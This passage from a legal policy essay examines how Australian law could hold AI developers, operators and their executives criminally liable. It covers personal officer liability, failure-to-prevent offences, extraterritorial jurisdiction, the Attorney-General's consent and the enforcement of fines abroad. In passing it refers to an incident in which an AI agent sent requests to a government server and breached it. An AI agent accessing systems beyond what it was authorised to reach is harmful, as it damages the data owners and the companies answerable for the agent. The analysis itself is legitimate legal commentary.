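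Workplace safety law goes furthest in holding company officers personally liable. It requires senior officers to exercise due diligence to make sure that the business complies, and a court can convict an officer even if it has not convicted the company. An officer who recklessly exposes someone to a risk of death or serious injury can go to prison. Prosecutors might use this law against a factory's managers if an agent that controlled its machinery injured a worker, but it does not apply to the breach of a statistics server.

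### Whether to charge executives for failing to prevent harm

Recommendation 8 does not specify whether executives should be liable under either option. Officials are most likely to use section 70.5A on foreign bribery as their model, and it applies only to companies. Avinash Singh of Astor Legal reads the proposal more broadly, telling Taylor that the new offence would hold "a company or individual" responsible. The published wording does not support that reading, although officials are free to recommend liability for individuals.

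Toby Walsh told Information Age in September that "the officers of this company need to be held accountable," and by November he was calling for criminal liability for the people in charge. He argues that a company pays a fine with its shareholders' money, so the executives who took the risk may lose nothing, whereas they would have to serve a prison sentence themselves.

Mehreen Faruqi, a Greens senator, said that AI companies would not take task forces or statements seriously, but "will respond to strength". She called for a halt to new data centres until Australia had suitable AI regulation, but did not call for prison sentences. Ed Santow told Dynamic Business that civil penalties would be "much more useful" than criminal ones.

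Walsh is right that personal liability would get executives' attention, but it could fall on the wrong person. A chief executive may set a release date that leaves no time for testing, while a safety manager signs the form that approves the run. Prosecutors would find it easier to prove that the manager signed the form than that the chief executive applied pressure. If they charged the manager, careful people would avoid the job.

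Personal liability could also make incidents harder to investigate. Individuals, unlike companies, can often refuse to answer questions that might incriminate them. An executive who fears prison also has a reason to keep her doubts out of emails and delay reporting to the government. Prosecutors would then depend more on employees willing to speak. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists whistleblower protection among the gaps in Britain's rules, and Australia would also need such protection if it charged executives.

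The due diligence duty in workplace safety law would avoid some of these problems. Officers must understand the main hazards, provide enough money and staff to control them, and make sure incident reports reach someone who acts on them. An AI version could apply to the executives who set budgets and deadlines as well as the person who signed the form. Parliament could use civil penalties for careless officers and reserve prison for those who knew of a serious danger and recklessly ignored it. That would give Walsh much of what he wants without convicting an executive of a break-in she did her best to prevent.

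### How far Australian law reaches foreign companies

The hacking offence can apply to a company that has never operated in Australia. Section 476.3 gives the computer offences extended geographical jurisdiction under section 15.1. A court can try a case if the conduct happened at least partly in Australia or had a result there. It can also try an Australian citizen or company for conduct anywhere, so the Brisbane wholesaler could face charges in Australia if its agent entered a server in Singapore.

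For a hacking charge, a foreign company's conduct will usually count as occurring partly in Australia. Under section 16.2, a person who sends an electronic communication to Australia from abroad, or causes someone to send one, is treated as acting partly in Australia. OpenAI's agent had to send requests to the Medicare server to get anything from it. If the server was in Australia and OpenAI caused the agent to send those requests, jurisdiction would not have been a serious obstacle to a charge.

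A failure-to-prevent offence would be harder to apply. The prosecution would be relying on something the company failed to do, such as monitor its agents, and that failure might have happened entirely in California. Section 15.1 would still apply if the offence required harm in Australia, but a foreign defendant has a defence if all its conduct took place in a country with no corresponding crime. American law does not appear to make it a crime to fail to prevent harm by an AI model. A developer could therefore avoid conviction even if it admitted that its precautions were poor.

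The defence would not help an Australian company, because it is unavailable when jurisdiction depends on the defendant's nationality, according to the Attorney-General's Department's guide to the Code (*15.1 Extended Geographical Jurisdiction Category A*). If Parliament copied the jurisdiction rule from section 70.5A unchanged, a developer in Sydney could be guilty even if a developer in San Francisco that did the same thing was not.

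Parliament can avoid this result by using the wider jurisdiction in section 15.4, which applies wherever the conduct and its results occur and has no defence based on foreign law. This would be too wide for an offence that covered harm anywhere in the world, because Australia would be claiming the right to judge every developer's conduct everywhere. It would be more reasonable for an offence limited to harm in Australia.

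A prosecution would then usually need the Attorney-General's written consent. Section 16.1 requires it when all the conduct took place in a foreign country and the defendant is neither an Australian citizen nor an Australian company. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *16.1 Attorney-General’s consent*, the Attorney-General should consider international law, relations with other countries, any foreign prosecution and the public interest. Police can arrest or charge someone before the Attorney-General consents.

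The consent rule would bring a minister into a decision that independent prosecutors normally make. A government trying to attract an AI company's investment might have to decide whether to allow that company's prosecution, possibly over objections from Washington. The rule has a sensible purpose, since such a prosecution can affect foreign relations. But refusing consent would be hard to explain if an Australian company had faced trial for the same failure. A hacking charge over the June incident would probably not have needed consent, because the agent's requests to the server would have meant that the conduct occurred partly in Australia.

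### Extradition and fines abroad

Extradition applies to people, not companies. If Australia charged an executive living in California, it could ask the United States to extradite them. The treaty between the two countries generally requires that the conduct be a crime in both, with a possible sentence of more than a year. Deliberate hacking should meet that test. A new crime of failing to supervise an AI model might not, because the United States may have no matching offence, which is also why a company could raise the defence in section 15.1.

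Most of the people who run the leading AI companies live outside Australia, and an Australian arrest warrant alone would not bring them to trial there. It would limit their travel, because they would have to avoid Australia and perhaps other countries that might extradite them.

A court can try and fine a company in its absence only if there is a lawful way to bring the company into the case, so the AI Standards could require foreign developers to appoint a representative in Australia. The Code's rules on violent material online provide a partial precedent. If a foreign company has no office in Australia but has an agent there, an official can give the company a notice by giving it to the agent, according to the Office of Parliamentary Counsel's text of section 474.41.

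Australia would also have trouble collecting the fine, because courts in most countries, including the United States, generally refuse to enforce another country's criminal fines. They often treat civil penalties payable to a foreign government the same way, so a civil regime would not solve the problem. Australia would have to collect from the company's assets in Australia, such as bank accounts, equipment or money owed by Australian customers. A large developer with Australian customers would probably pay to keep them, but one that only published open weights might have nothing there to seize.

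The courts can reach an Australian operator's money, records and directors. If Parliament extended the new offence to operators without solving these enforcement problems, prosecutors could charge the Brisbane wholesaler much more easily than the American company that trained its model. The smaller company would then bear most of the consequences of a failure by both, which is what the British committee wanted to prevent.
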